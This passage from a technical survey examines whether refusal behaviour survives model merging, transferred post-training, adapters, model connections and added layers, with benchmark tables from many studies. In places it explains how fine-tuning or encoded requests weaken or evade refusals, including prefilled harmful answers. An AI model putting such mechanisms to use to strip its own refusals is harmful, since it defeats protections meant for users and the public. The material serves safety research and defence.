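θ_repaired,i = θ_tuned,i + αe^(−sᵢ)Δᵢ, with α = 0.1 × ‖τ_skill‖ / ‖Δ‖

The factor α keeps the safety vector small compared with the weight changes that taught the skill. The interference score sᵢ is high where the safety vector shares directions with those changes, so the method adds less of the safety vector there.

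Wu and colleagues tested the repair on three public specialist models built on Llama 3 8B. The table shows the share of unsafe answers, averaged over four sets of harmful questions, and accuracy in each specialist's field. Safe LoRA, an earlier method, tries to preserve safety by keeping only the part of a fine-tuning update that lies along the alignment directions.

| Model | Unsafe: code | Unsafe: mathematics | Unsafe: medicine | Accuracy: code | Accuracy: mathematics | Accuracy: medicine |
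|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist, before repair | 80.2% | 47.1% | 8.3% | 67.4% | 59.7% | 73.7% |
| Safe LoRA | 4.8% | 57.6% | 4.8% | 53.7% | 3.0% | 56.9% |
| RESTA | 2.0% | 4.2% | 23.3% | 61.6% | 44.3% | 61.7% |
| EnchTable, attention and MLP | 4.6% | 1.8% | 0.9% | 64.7% | 59.9% | 73.6% |
| EnchTable, MLP only | 1.9% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 64.4% | 59.6% | 73.8% |

Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the ordinary chat model, scored 3.0% on the same questions. EnchTable brought the specialist models close to or below that figure, with little loss of skill. RESTA made the medical model less safe and reduced the mathematics model's accuracy by a quarter. At least one of these specialists, MAmmoTH2-8B-Plus, was built from the pretrained Llama 3, so the repair may have added safety behaviour that the model never had.

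Because memory was limited, the MLP-only version changed just the eight middle layers, but it still gave fewer unsafe answers than the version that also changed attention. This fits Zong and colleagues' finding that MLP weights account for most of the refusal behaviour and that adding more safety weights can weaken it. However, Wu and colleagues changed layers outside the group that came first in those searches, so the two studies together don't identify a single location.

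EnchTable's results depend on its components and settings. The attention-only version left 2.9% of the code model's answers unsafe. Omitting the linear approximation raised that share to 63.7%, and omitting the scaling raised it to 80.6%. The code model's unsafe share stayed below the chat model's 3.0% only when the multiplier in α was between about 0.10 and 0.14. EnchTable was also less effective on a Mistral programming model, where it reduced the unsafe share from 64.8% to 15.0%.

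### Repairing only some layers

SafeMERGE, from Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, changes only the layers that appear to have lost their safety. The researchers fine-tune one adapter on the new task and another on safe answers to harmful requests. They also compute V, the difference between the chat model and its pretrained version, for each layer. The method then compares the task adapter's change ΔW with a version of that change reshaped by V:

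ρ = cos(ΔW, CΔW), where C = VVᵀ/‖V‖

If ρ falls below a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.8, the method treats the layer as unsafe and replaces its change with a weighted average of the two adapters. Otherwise it leaves the layer alone.

The table shows two of the models after training on GSM8K's school math problems. DirectHarm is a set of harmful requests, and lower scores are safer.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B: DirectHarm | Qwen2.5-7B: GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B: DirectHarm |
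|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 73.8% | 11.3% | 54.6% | 14.2% |
| Fine-tuned, no repair | 78.2% | 28.3% | 77.0% | 22.1% |
| Farn and colleagues' averaging | 77.1% | 13.5% | 65.7% | 17.7% |
| RESTA | 74.2% | 11.9% | 56.3% | 18.3% |
| Safe LoRA | 77.9% | 15.1% | 78.1% | 19.4% |
| SafeMERGE | 78.5% | 8.8% | 78.4% | 10.1% |

SafeMERGE kept the whole gain in mathematics and left both models safer than the original chat models. They could end up safer because the safe adapter adds new safety training to what the recipient already had. That adapter was trained on the same *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* data as ReasonAny's safety-tuned model, which raises the same concern about exaggerated refusal. The general tests in these results cover knowledge and instruction following, and wouldn't detect exaggerated refusal.

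The test also measures only whether a layer moved along the alignment directions, not whether it moved towards refusal or away from it. Multiplying by C can't reverse a change, so ρ is never negative. A change that exactly reversed the alignment training (ΔW = −V) would get the same score as one that repeated it (ΔW = V). SubSafe-Merge has the same limitation but uses the opposite rule, treating movement along the safety directions as damage.

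Two opposite rules can both appear to work if most of the benefit comes from making the final weights more like those of a safe model. Still, the choice of layers does seem to matter. When Djuhera and colleagues chose them by the size of the weight change instead of by ρ, Llama's harmful response rate was 17.4% instead of 8.8%, and its GSM8K score fell to 42.1%. Merging the same number of randomly chosen layers would show more clearly how much the alignment directions contribute.

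How well a repair works can depend heavily on the kind of fine-tuning. Safe LoRA preserved mathematical skill in Djuhera and colleagues' models, which were trained with small adapters, but destroyed it in Wu and colleagues' specialist, which had been trained much more extensively. Safe LoRA did work well when Wu and colleagues tried it on a programming adapter, cutting unsafe answers from 27.3% to 2.7% with little loss of skill.

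### Combining complete domain and alignment vectors

MergeAlign adds a specialist's whole task vector and a chat model's whole task vector to the pretrained model they share. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, present it as a way to make a specialist safe:

θ_merged = θ_pretrained + τ_domain + τ_alignment

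But θ_pretrained + τ_alignment is the chat model, so at λ = 1 the formula also describes adding a specialist's skill to a safe recipient. A merge at that setting can therefore directly test whether the recipient's refusals survive.

They did in that test. The table gives the percentage of safe answers to harmful questions from the BeaverTails dataset and the average accuracy on tests in each field.

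| Model | Medicine: safe answers | Medicine: accuracy | Finance: safe answers | Finance: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 99.3 | 58.1 | 99.3 | 70.8 |
| Specialist | 67.8 | 61.4 | 79.7 | 74.5 |
| SLERP | 95.5 | 62.2 | 96.3 | 73.2 |
| MergeAlign | 99.7 | 61.3 | 99.7 | 74.1 |

The merged models gained nearly all of each specialist's advantage and were as safe as the chat model. The specialists had weak refusals, but adding their vectors at full strength did no visible harm. Models merged with SLERP were slightly less safe, as one would expect, since averaging the models dilutes the safety training. Reducing either coefficient in MergeAlign below 1 made the results worse.

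The researchers didn't report a separate test of exaggerated refusal. One of their examples of improved safety is a question about how to make a walkway slippery. The medical specialist model answered it, while the merged model advised against doing it.

MergeAlign also made a Qwen2.5 programming model safer with little effect on its programming skill, but it made Qwen2.5-Math-7B worse at both safety and mathematics. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that mathematical reasoning is especially sensitive to weight changes. Distance from the shared pretrained model is another possible cause, since other merges with Qwen's mathematical models have collapsed too. Randomly dropping half the weight changes with DARE improved the mathematics merge but didn't fully restore its mathematical skill.

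### Keeping safety and skill on separate weights

LED-Merging (short for location, election and disjoint) uses gradients to find the neurons that matter most for each task, and is designed to keep safety and skill changes from affecting the same neurons. It was unreliable in ReasonAny's comparisons.

Lin and colleagues' own method, Sparse Complementary Fusion, needs no example data. It never averages two weights, but copies a selected few from one model into the other. It scores each weight by

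importance = |θ_B − θ_A| × D

where D measures how much a group of weights differs between the two models once the method converts each group into a set of probabilities. Only weights with unusually high scores change, about 5–15% of each layer.

The researchers used it to merge the reasoning and safety specialists from their layer test. The merged model scored higher than both parents on all seven safety tests. Its average across reasoning, instruction and safety tests was about three points higher than the better parent's. As with SafeMERGE, the safety specialist supplied safety training that the reasoning model didn't have.

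Copying so few weights also helped to prevent collapse. The researchers merged two 32-billion-parameter models specialised in mathematics and science, each of which solved more than 95% of GSM8K's problems. Task arithmetic produced a model that solved 27% and often repeated itself endlessly, while the sparse merge solved 95%. But a sparse merge can still fail to add a skill. Merging Llama-3-8B-Instruct with MAmmoTH2-8B-Plus this way lowered the chat model's GSM8K score from 73% to 72%, and its scores on two broader tests by 9 and 14 points.

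### What the repairs require

These repairs take little compute compared with safety training from scratch. Thakkar and colleagues merged their models in three to four minutes on one GPU, and SafeMERGE's merging step can run on CPUs. EnchTable's safety vector takes some training to produce, but engineers can reuse it for other models with the same architecture. When a composition weakens refusals, someone with the right materials can often restore most of them without giving up the new skill. Shallow alignment may be part of the reason, since a repair that changes how answers begin could restore many refusals.

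These methods mainly require a safe model with compatible weights. Farn and colleagues use the chat model from before fine-tuning, MergeAlign uses a chat model from the same family, and SafeMERGE and EnchTable need additional training on safe or harmful examples. Compatible safe models are easy to find for popular open-weight models, but a developer whose new model has a different architecture, or has weights already far from the old model's, may have nothing suitable to merge with.

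Engineers also need to know when a model has lost a safety behaviour. They can detect lost refusals with a list of harmful requests, and derive a safety vector from a model that refuses and one that doesn't. To restore honesty or a willingness to accept correction in the same way, they would need a pair of models that differ mainly in that trait, and a test that could distinguish the two models.

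## Moving safety training onto a stronger pretrained model

Each time developers produce a new pretrained model, they usually have to repeat the instruction and safety training that turned the previous one into a chat model. They call this stage post-training. Because it is expensive, several groups have tried to reuse it by taking the changes that post-training made to an old model and applying them to a newer or larger one. The safety training then stays the same while the model beneath it changes. (EnchTable reuses a safety vector in a similar way, but here the vector carries the whole of post-training.)

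### Adding old post-training to new weights

If the old and new pretrained models have the same architecture, the reuse is simple addition:

θ_new = θ_new-pretrained + (θ_old-tuned − θ_old-pretrained)

The part in brackets is the task vector for all of post-training, which Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) named the chat vector in *Chat Vector*. As with MergeAlign, the same sum also describes the old chat model plus everything the extra pretraining changed. The method is therefore a merge at λ = 1 with a donor that has had more pretraining but no fine-tuning.

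To give Llama 2 a new language, Huang and colleagues continued pretraining the 13-billion-parameter model on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese text, then added the chat vector from Llama-2-chat. To test safety, they asked 200 Chinese questions in each of seven categories and had GPT-3.5 judge the answers. The table shows the share of unsafe answers and how many answers were in Chinese.

| Model | Unsafe: insults | Unsafe: crime | Unsafe: average of seven categories | Answers in Chinese |
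|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese pretraining and fine-tuning | 66.0% | 37.5% | 21.4% | 99.9% |
| Chinese pretraining, then chat vector | 13.5% | 8.0% | 6.1% | 62.6% |
| Chinese pretraining and fine-tuning, then chat vector | 7.5% | 2.5% | 3.4% | 100% |
| Llama-2-chat, then Chinese pretraining and fine-tuning | 13.0% | 14.5% | 7.9% | 99.9% |

Adding the vector to the fine-tuned Chinese model removed most of its unsafe answers without affecting its Chinese. In the last row, the Chinese training came second, applied to a model that was already safe. That model gave more than twice as many unsafe answers, so further training seems to have weakened safety behaviour that adding the vector afterwards could supply. The comparison doesn't include the original Llama-2-chat, so it can't show what share of that model's safety survived the move.

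On prompts chosen to provoke offensive text, adding the vector after Chinese pretraining also lowered the average toxicity score from 0.16 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. The share of outputs that counted as toxic fell to about an eighth of its previous level.

The result for a second Chinese model was less reassuring. With the vector at full strength, only 0.7% of its answers were unsafe, but only 20.9% were in Chinese. Halving the vector brought nearly all the answers back into Chinese but raised the unsafe share to 16.2%. For insults alone, the unsafe share rose from 2.5% to 47.5%. The full vector had partly suppressed the model's newly learned Chinese and returned it to English, so the low unsafe rate is weak evidence that its safety training works in Chinese.

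In *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data*, Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2024) tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in seven languages, including Amharic and Tamil. With the chat vector, both models did better than the original chat models on two tests of toxic and hateful language. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the Llama version scored 11 points below the original. None of these tests measures refusal. The original models may also have understood these languages poorly, so some of the improvement could come from better language skills.

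### From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *PARAM∆ FOR DIRECT WEIGHT MIXING*, used the same formula, which they call ParamΔ, to add Llama 3's post-training to the pretrained Llama 3.1, a newer version of the general-purpose model. The table shows some of the results for the 70-billion-parameter models.

| Test | Llama 3 Instruct | Llama 3.1 with Llama 3's post-training | Llama 3.1 Instruct |
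|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 82.0 | 81.7 | 83.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 81.5 | 83.9 | 87.7 |
| MATH | 50.0 | 49.8 | 66.2 |
| GPQA (hard science questions) | 40.6 | 42.2 | 46.7 |
| Average of all 12 tests | 76.2 | 75.9 | 80.1 |

The combined model reached about 95% of the official Llama 3.1 Instruct's average score without any training. But Llama 3 Instruct had already reached 95%, so replacing the pretrained model did not raise the average. The experiment shows that post-trained skills can move to a new version of a model. It does not show whether safety behaviour moves with them, because none of the 12 tests measures refusal, toxicity or any other aspect of safety.

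Much of the improvement from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 came from post-training. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) combined each version's 8-billion-parameter pretrained model with the other version's post-training. On MATH, Llama 3 Instruct scored 28.8% and Llama 3.1 Instruct scored 50.3%. The new pretrained model with the old post-training scored 29.9%, while the old pretrained model with the new post-training scored 44.7%. An experiment that holds post-training fixed therefore leaves out any capability that developers add at that stage, including much of the mathematical skill here. None of the paper's six tests on these models measured safety.

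Cao and colleagues also tested a case where the pretrained model had clearly learned something new. They briefly continued pretraining Llama 3.1 on a document about an invented neuroscientist, Dr. Fantasy, then added the official post-training. The resulting models answered 76.7% of questions about him correctly, while the ordinary chat models answered none correctly. The 8-billion-parameter model followed instructions as well as before, but its score on a tool-use test fell from 67.9 to 56.5. Variation in the test set-up may account for part of that drop. If it doesn't, even a little extra pretraining can weaken some post-trained behaviours more than others.

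To predict such results, Cao and colleagues propose taking the new pretrained model's score and adding the points that post-training gave the old one. Across more than 500 scores for each model size, this rule explained over 99% of the variation, though some of that agreement probably comes from mixing very easy and very hard tests. For the 70-billion-parameter model on MATH, the rule predicts 16.2 + 50.0 − 27.5 = 38.7, but the actual score was 49.8. They did not try the rule on refusals.

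### When the pretrained models have drifted apart

Lin and colleagues measured how far apart two pretrained models can be before the transfer fails. They took five checkpoints (copies saved during training) of OLMo 2 7B, fine-tuned each on the same 220,000 mathematics examples, and added each resulting vector to the other checkpoints. The table shows how each vector affected the last checkpoint, which solved 65.5% of GSM8K problems before any fine-tuning.

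| Source of the vector | Source checkpoint's own score before fine-tuning | Last checkpoint's score with the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1 | 13.2% | 19.6% |
| Checkpoint 2 | 19.4% | 17.3% |
| Checkpoint 3 | 24.4% | 70.3% |
| Checkpoint 4 | 64.5% | 77.1% |
| Checkpoint 5 (the last one itself) | 65.5% | 75.5% |

Between checkpoints 3 and 4, OLMo's developers switched from general web text to higher-quality and more technical data, and the GSM8K score rose by 40 points. The vector made just before this small capability jump still gave about half the benefit of fine-tuning the last checkpoint directly. The two earliest vectors did severe damage. These vectors were for mathematics, and a safety vector might remain useful after more or less drift.

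Lin and colleagues attribute the pattern to linear mode connectivity, meaning that a straight path of low error usually connects nearby models. Zhou, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking at the Right Size*, found such paths between pretrained models and their post-trained versions. The damage was also easy to repair with further fine-tuning. The last checkpoint with the first vector added then solved 78.6% of the problems, slightly more than it did with fine-tuning alone.

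### Applying the correction to the outputs

Vector addition can't move safety training to a larger model, because the weights don't match. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, avoided this problem by working with probabilities instead. Their method, emulated fine-tuning, runs three models at once and computes the probability of each possible next token as

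log p = log p_large-pretrained + (log p_small-tuned − log p_small-pretrained) − log Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The models need the same vocabulary but can differ in size and architecture.

The justification comes from reinforcement learning. Suppose fine-tuning maximises a reward r while a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to its pretrained version. The best solution is then

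p_tuned ∝ p_pretrained × e^(r/β)

The difference between the tuned and pretrained models' log probabilities is the reward, up to scaling and a constant. Any fine-tuned model therefore implies a reward, even if its developers never wrote one down. Emulated fine-tuning applies the small model's implied reward to the large pretrained model.

As an example, suppose a user makes a harmful request, and the answer can begin with only two tokens, "Sorry" or "Sure".

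| Token | Small pretrained | Small tuned | Multiplier | Large pretrained | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 0.10 | 0.90 | 9 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| "Sure" | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.106 | 0.19 |

Post-training made the small model nine times as likely to say "Sorry" and a ninth as likely to say "Sure". Applying those multipliers to the large pretrained model raises its chance of refusing from 5% to 81%. The result depends on the large model's starting probability. If that had been 1%, the same multipliers would have raised it to only 45%.

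Mitchell and colleagues tested the method on the Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon families, using GPT-4 as the judge. Applying a small model's fine-tuning to a large pretrained model closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small and large chat models, but improved helpfulness less. Applying a large model's fine-tuning to a small pretrained model mostly improved helpfulness.

They studied harmlessness in a separate experiment with two fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B, one trained to be helpful and the other to be harmless. They mixed the two corrections in different proportions and applied each mix to pretrained models with 7 and 70 billion parameters. The larger model gave more helpful answers for a given rate of harmful ones. Because this result compares the best available mixes, it doesn't show that harmful answers stay equally rare when the same correction is applied to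 a larger pretrained model.

*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested that case more directly with the same formula. Liu, Han and colleagues applied the correction from Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model to the 70-billion-parameter pretrained model. Their toxicity test, based on ToxiGen, gives the model a list of hateful statements, which the model should not continue.

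| Model | Toxic outputs | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 7B chat model | 0.0% | 23.0% |
| 70B pretrained model | 67.4% | 9.6% |
| 70B pretrained model with the 7B correction | 0.0% | 32.0% |
| 70B chat model | 0.0% | 51.8% |

The correction removed all the measured toxicity, and the combined model was better at mathematics than the 7B chat model that supplied the correction. This is good evidence that a fixed correction can keep working on a more capable model. However, the test was easy. Every chat model scored zero for toxicity, so a moderate weakening of the safety training might not have shown up. The combined model also scored 20 points below the 70B chat model in mathematics, so its gain in capability was smaller than expected for its size.

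*ALIGNBEAM* (2026) reports refusal results for a related method, which mixes a small aligned model's predictions directly into another model's. Mixing for only the first three steps of the answer raised the share of harmful AdvBench requests that Llama-3.1-8B refused from 17.5% to 92.7%. Mixing beyond six steps added little. This fits the earlier evidence that refusal depends mainly on the first few tokens, and suggests that a small model can supply much of the refusal behaviour. The method kept refusals of harmless requests below 27%, which is still a substantial rate.

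### When the correction should fail

The weight and output methods are closely related. Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, show that when post-training changes the weights only slightly,

log p_tuned − log p_pretrained ≈ τ · ∇log p_pretrained

where τ is the chat vector and ∇ gives the effect of each weight on the token's log-probability. Within one model, the two methods therefore make roughly the same correction. On a new model they can differ. The effect of adding τ to the weights depends on how the new model uses those weights, whereas emulated fine-tuning takes its correction entirely from the old pair of models.

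Adding the chat vector should therefore fail if the new model represents harmful requests differently, because the vector would then change weights that no longer control refusal. There is some evidence that related models represent them similarly. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) describes swapping safety directions between the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. Both models became safer, and the smaller one improved more with the larger one's direction than with its own. But both models come from one developer and had already been safety-trained, so the result may not extend to a new pretrained model.

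*LLM Alignment--Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) reports that refusal did not reliably carry over when models were adapted to work with text in a transformed form that kept its meaning. The models still behaved safely on ordinary text but failed on 40.3% of the transformed safety tests. Adding examples of refusals in ordinary text lowered the failure rate only to 38.3%, while adding refusals in the transformed form restored much of the safety behaviour. The experiment changed only the form of the input, but a new pretrained model that encodes requests differently could cause a similar problem.

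Zong and colleagues found that refusal also depends on how weights interact, so a chat vector transferred in full could still lose some of its effect if pretraining has changed the surrounding weights.

Emulated fine-tuning has a different weakness, because it relies on the small tuned model to recognise harm. Suppose a harmful request is in a code that only the large model can read. The small tuned model might then give "Sorry" and "Sure" the same probabilities as the small untuned model does, making both multipliers 1. In the example above, the large model's chance of refusing would stay at 5%, even if the small tuned model reliably refuses harmful requests that it understands.

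## Attaching adapters, layers and encoders to a safety-trained model

Engineers can also add a skill by attaching a new part to a safety-trained model. In the simplest versions, they freeze the original weights and train only the new part.

A model's behaviour can change even when its original weights are frozen. Each layer works on the output of the layer below, so a new part that alters one layer's output also alters the input to every frozen layer above it. Suppose a frozen unit triggers a refusal whenever its input exceeds 1, and a harmful request normally produces an input of 1.2. If an attached part lowers that input to 0.8, the model complies, even though the unit itself is unchanged. Safety training tuned the frozen weights to the inputs they received in the original model, so they may respond differently to others.

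### Adapters

The most common attachment is a low-rank adapter, known as LoRA. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, it adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small. If d and k are both 4,096 and r is 16, W contains 16,777,216 weights. The adapter contains 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072, or 0.8% as many. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the adapter changes nothing at first.

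*SaLoRA* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested four chat models before and after training adapters on Alpaca, the general instruction data that also weakened Qwen's refusals in Ma, Shi and colleagues' merges. The table shows the rates of harmful responses to AdvBench requests, as judged by Llama Guard 3. The last column shows the rates with the paper's own protective method.

| Model | No adapter | LoRA, rank 16 | LoRA, rank 32 | SaLoRA, rank 16 |
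|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B chat | 0.0% | 23.7% | 31.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama-2-13B chat | 0.0% | 15.7% | 13.8% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.4% | 11.7% | 8.7% | 2.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 47.8% | 82.5% | 71.7% | 31.7% |

Attaching an ordinary adapter made every model comply more often, and doubling the adapter's rank had no consistent effect. The training data mattered more than the rank. For example, adapters trained on commonsense questions raised the smaller Llama 2 model's compliance rate to only 6–9%.

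Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, trained adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on school mathematics, medical questions and general instructions. Across three lists of harmful requests, the model complied with 34–39% after the mathematics training, 33–38% after the medical training and 34.5–39.5% after the general training. In a separate experiment in the paper, the original model complied with 7% of harmful requests.

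Other researchers found little or no damage. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), only a one-billion-parameter Llama became more harmful on average. Two 8-billion-parameter models were about as harmful after training as before, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen, which had been quite harmful, became less so. Harmfulness generally rose during the first two passes through the training data and then fell, so the measured effect depends partly on when training stops. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a harmless adapter raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama's refusal rate from 82% to 95%.

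Results differ even for the same model and subject. With a mathematics adapter, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 7.5% of harmful requests in Ma, Shi and colleagues' tests, 28% in Djuhera and colleagues' and 34–39% in Asif and Mohammadi Amiri's. The requests, judges and training differed. Chance also affects the results. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five copies of a model on Alpaca in the same way and found that the copies' harmfulness scores varied. A safety test of one adapter is therefore weak evidence about another, even one trained in the same way.

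Refusal rates can also miss some of the damage. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on Dolly, another instruction dataset. When the fine-tuned model answered a harmful request, it sometimes produced threats and sexual insults, which they had not seen from the original model.

### Why harmless training can weaken refusals

To find the cause, Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of the original Llama 2 chat model to distinguish harmful exchanges from harmless ones, then applied them to the same model with an adapter. Accuracy fell by more than 10% in every layer, so the adapter had altered the signals that normally accompany a refusal. Their explanation is that harmless prompts also activate the weights involved in refusal, so training on those prompts interferes with those weights.

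Their method, SaLoRA, filters the adapter's effect through a fixed matrix C:

W′ = W + C(BA − B₀A₀), where C = I − UUᵀ

B₀ and A₀ are the adapter's starting values, and U contains the main directions of a layer's output on about 300 harmful prompts with safe answers. Multiplying by C removes anything the adapter would add along those directions. SubSafe-Merge does something similar after training, but finds its directions by comparing weights. SaLoRA kept the three Llama models within a few points of their original rates and made Mistral safer. The test may somewhat overstate how well SaLoRA works, because the harmful prompts used to calculate U came from the same dataset as the test requests.

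Asif and Mohammadi Amiri use a penalty instead of a filter. RefusalGuard learns small edits to the outputs of selected layers, with all the original weights frozen, and training minimises

L = L_task + γ × (squared length of the part of each edit that lies along the refusal directions)

Raising γ strengthens the penalty on edits that would interfere with refusal. In one series of runs with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model complied with 41% of harmful requests when γ was 0, 12% when it was 0.1 and 7% when it was 0.5. The task score fell from 78.1% to 77.2% and then 74.9%. Much of the paper's training includes ten harmful examples as a stress test, so these runs are better evidence about the penalty than about harmless training. In the mathematics, medical and general-instruction experiments, RefusalGuard kept compliance with harmful requests between 3.5% and 5.5%, and task accuracy was about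 two points lower than with LoRA.

How a model learned to refuse may also matter. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, found that half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information". They suspected that such a formulaic refusal is easy to learn and just as easy to overwrite. In their experiments, a model learned a stock refusal about as fast as an unrelated fixed sentence, within roughly 100 training steps.

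They then taught pretrained models to refuse, using either stock refusals or answers that explained why the request was harmful, and continued training them on harmless data. This further training raised Mistral's harmful response rate from 24% to 87% with stock refusals and from 11% to 70% with explanations. Mistral was safer with explanations both before and after the further training, but its harmful response rate rose by almost as much (about 60 points, compared with 63). Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose slightly more with explanations (30 points) than with stock refusals (26 points). These results are clearer evidence that explanations make a model safer initially than that they make its safety last longer.

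### Combining and detaching adapters

An engineer who wants several skills can add several adapters to the same matrix:

W′ = W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

The adapters' weight changes add up, but their effects on behaviour may not. In the earlier example, two adapters that each lower the refusal unit's input from 1.2 to 1.05 are harmless separately. Together they lower it to 0.9 and the refusal disappears, which testing each adapter by itself would not reveal.

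*Palette* (2026) reduces such interference by training each adapter to reproduce the original model's internal activity on every subject except its own. The adapter then has almost no effect on other subjects, so engineers can add several together without retraining. Palette's adapters relax refusals in particular fields for authorised users, but the same approach could in principle help with adapters that add skills. It would not protect refusals within an adapter's own field, so a medical adapter could still weaken the model's refusals of harmful medical requests.

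Detaching an adapter removes the added skill and restores the original model exactly, including its refusals, because W′ becomes W again. This works only if the engineer has kept W unchanged or can reconstruct it. SaLoRA, for instance, folds the adapter's starting values into the frozen matrix, so an engineer has to store those values to undo the change.

A developer can also switch an adapter off for only part of the work. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) left the adapter on while the model wrote its answer, but tried a separate safety check with the adapter on and off. In this check, a classifier reads the model's internal activity for signs of harm. Harmless fine-tuning quickly weakened the model's own ability to stop partway through a harmful answer, but the classifier still led to refusal nearly 100% of the time, even after an attacker had supplied the first 1,000 tokens.

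The check worked about equally well with the adapter on or off, and slightly better with it off for Gemma-2-9B. These models therefore still represented harm internally after they had become more likely to cause it. But Li and colleagues' classifiers lost accuracy on Llama 2, so how much of this signal survives probably depends on the adapter and on where the classifier is applied.

### Connecting two frozen models

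An adapter has to learn its skill from training examples. CALM, which Bansal, Samanta and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Augmented LLMs*, introduced, instead connects the recipient to a donor that already has the skill. Both models stay frozen and process the same text:

1. At every fourth layer of the donor, CALM takes the internal vector for each token.
2. A trained matrix converts these vectors to the size that the recipient uses.
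3. A cross-attention layer compares the recipient's vector with the converted vectors and returns a weighted mixture of them, giving the most weight to the most relevant.
4. CALM adds the mixture to the recipient's vector, and the recipient's next layer works on the sum.

In symbols,

H_new = H_recipient + f_cross(f_proj(H_donor), H_recipient)

where f_proj is the conversion and f_cross the cross-attention. Engineers train only these two parts. Unlike a merge, this works for models of different sizes, but every token has to pass through both of them.

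In one demonstration, the donor had memorised numbers for 25,000 invented keys but was bad at arithmetic, while the recipient could do arithmetic but didn't know the keys. Connected, they could solve sums written with the keys, including keys that had not appeared in the examples used to train the connection. In another, the researchers attached a small code model to Google's PaLM2-S. Results on writing and explaining code improved by 40% relative to PaLM2-S alone, about as much as with full fine-tuning. (A relative gain of 40% would take a score of 20 to 28, not to 60.)

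Bansal and colleagues tested CALM on this key arithmetic, on languages with little training data and on code, none of which measures refusal. They argue that CALM preserves existing capabilities because the original weights stay intact, but this is certain only when the connection is off. While the connection is on, the donor's contribution reaches every later layer of the recipient and could disturb refusals, as an adapter can.

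### Adding layers

Depth up-scaling enlarges a model by adding layers, usually copies of its existing ones. *Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling* (Cao, Wang and Aletras, 2025) compares several versions by expanding Llama-3.1-8B from 32 layers to 48, for a total of 11.5 billion parameters.

SOLAR, one of these methods, takes two copies of the model, keeps the bottom 24 layers of one and the top 24 of the other, and stacks them. Layers 9 to 24 appear twice in the result. Stacking changes the model's behaviour immediately, and engineers have to train all the layers afterwards.

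LLaMA Pro avoids the sudden change. It inserts a copied layer after every second original layer and sets two of the copy's matrices to zero. A layer normally adds the results of its attention and MLP parts to the vector it receives:

u = h + W_O × a(h)

h_next = u + W_down × m(u)

Here h is the incoming vector, a and m are the calculations inside the two parts, and W_O and W_down are their output matrices. If both matrices are zero, h_next equals h, so the new layer passes on its input unchanged. A safety-trained model expanded this way would at first refuse exactly the same requests as before. Engineers then train only the new layers, and each change to them alters the input to the frozen layers above.

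Cao, Wang and Aletras propose a method that builds each new layer from its two neighbours. It first matches units that do similar jobs, since units in the same position in different layers may have nothing in common. It also starts the output matrices at zero. New layers worked best in the upper half of the network, where they don't change the lower half's calculations. The lower half includes layers 8 to 11, which contributed most to refusal in Zong and colleagues' searches. An expanded model might therefore still detect harmful requests but lose the later steps that turn detection into a refusal. Cao and colleagues' experiments don't test this, because they start from a pretrained Llama and measure general, biomedical and legal knowledge.

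Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026), in *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, combined the lower layers of an aligned model with the upper layers of its pretrained version, without adding any layers. They tried every possible split in Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 models with about 7 billion parameters. They wanted more varied output, because aligned models tend to give similar answers when asked the same thing repeatedly.

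At almost every split, the joined models' answers varied more in meaning than the aligned model's. With Llama 2, translations and summaries generally improved as more layers came from the aligned model. With Qwen, the aligned model did worse than the pretrained one, probably because the researchers left out the formatting that chat models expect.

The tests covered translation, summaries, stories and dialogue, but not refusal. The joined models are well suited to a refusal test. If Chu and colleagues are right that refusal is a circuit with several stages, at some splits the aligned layers should detect a harmful request and the pretrained layers should still produce an answer. Nobody yet knows how well refusals survive in any of these stacked or joined models, how they change as new layers train, or whether the position of the new layers matters.

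### Vision encoders

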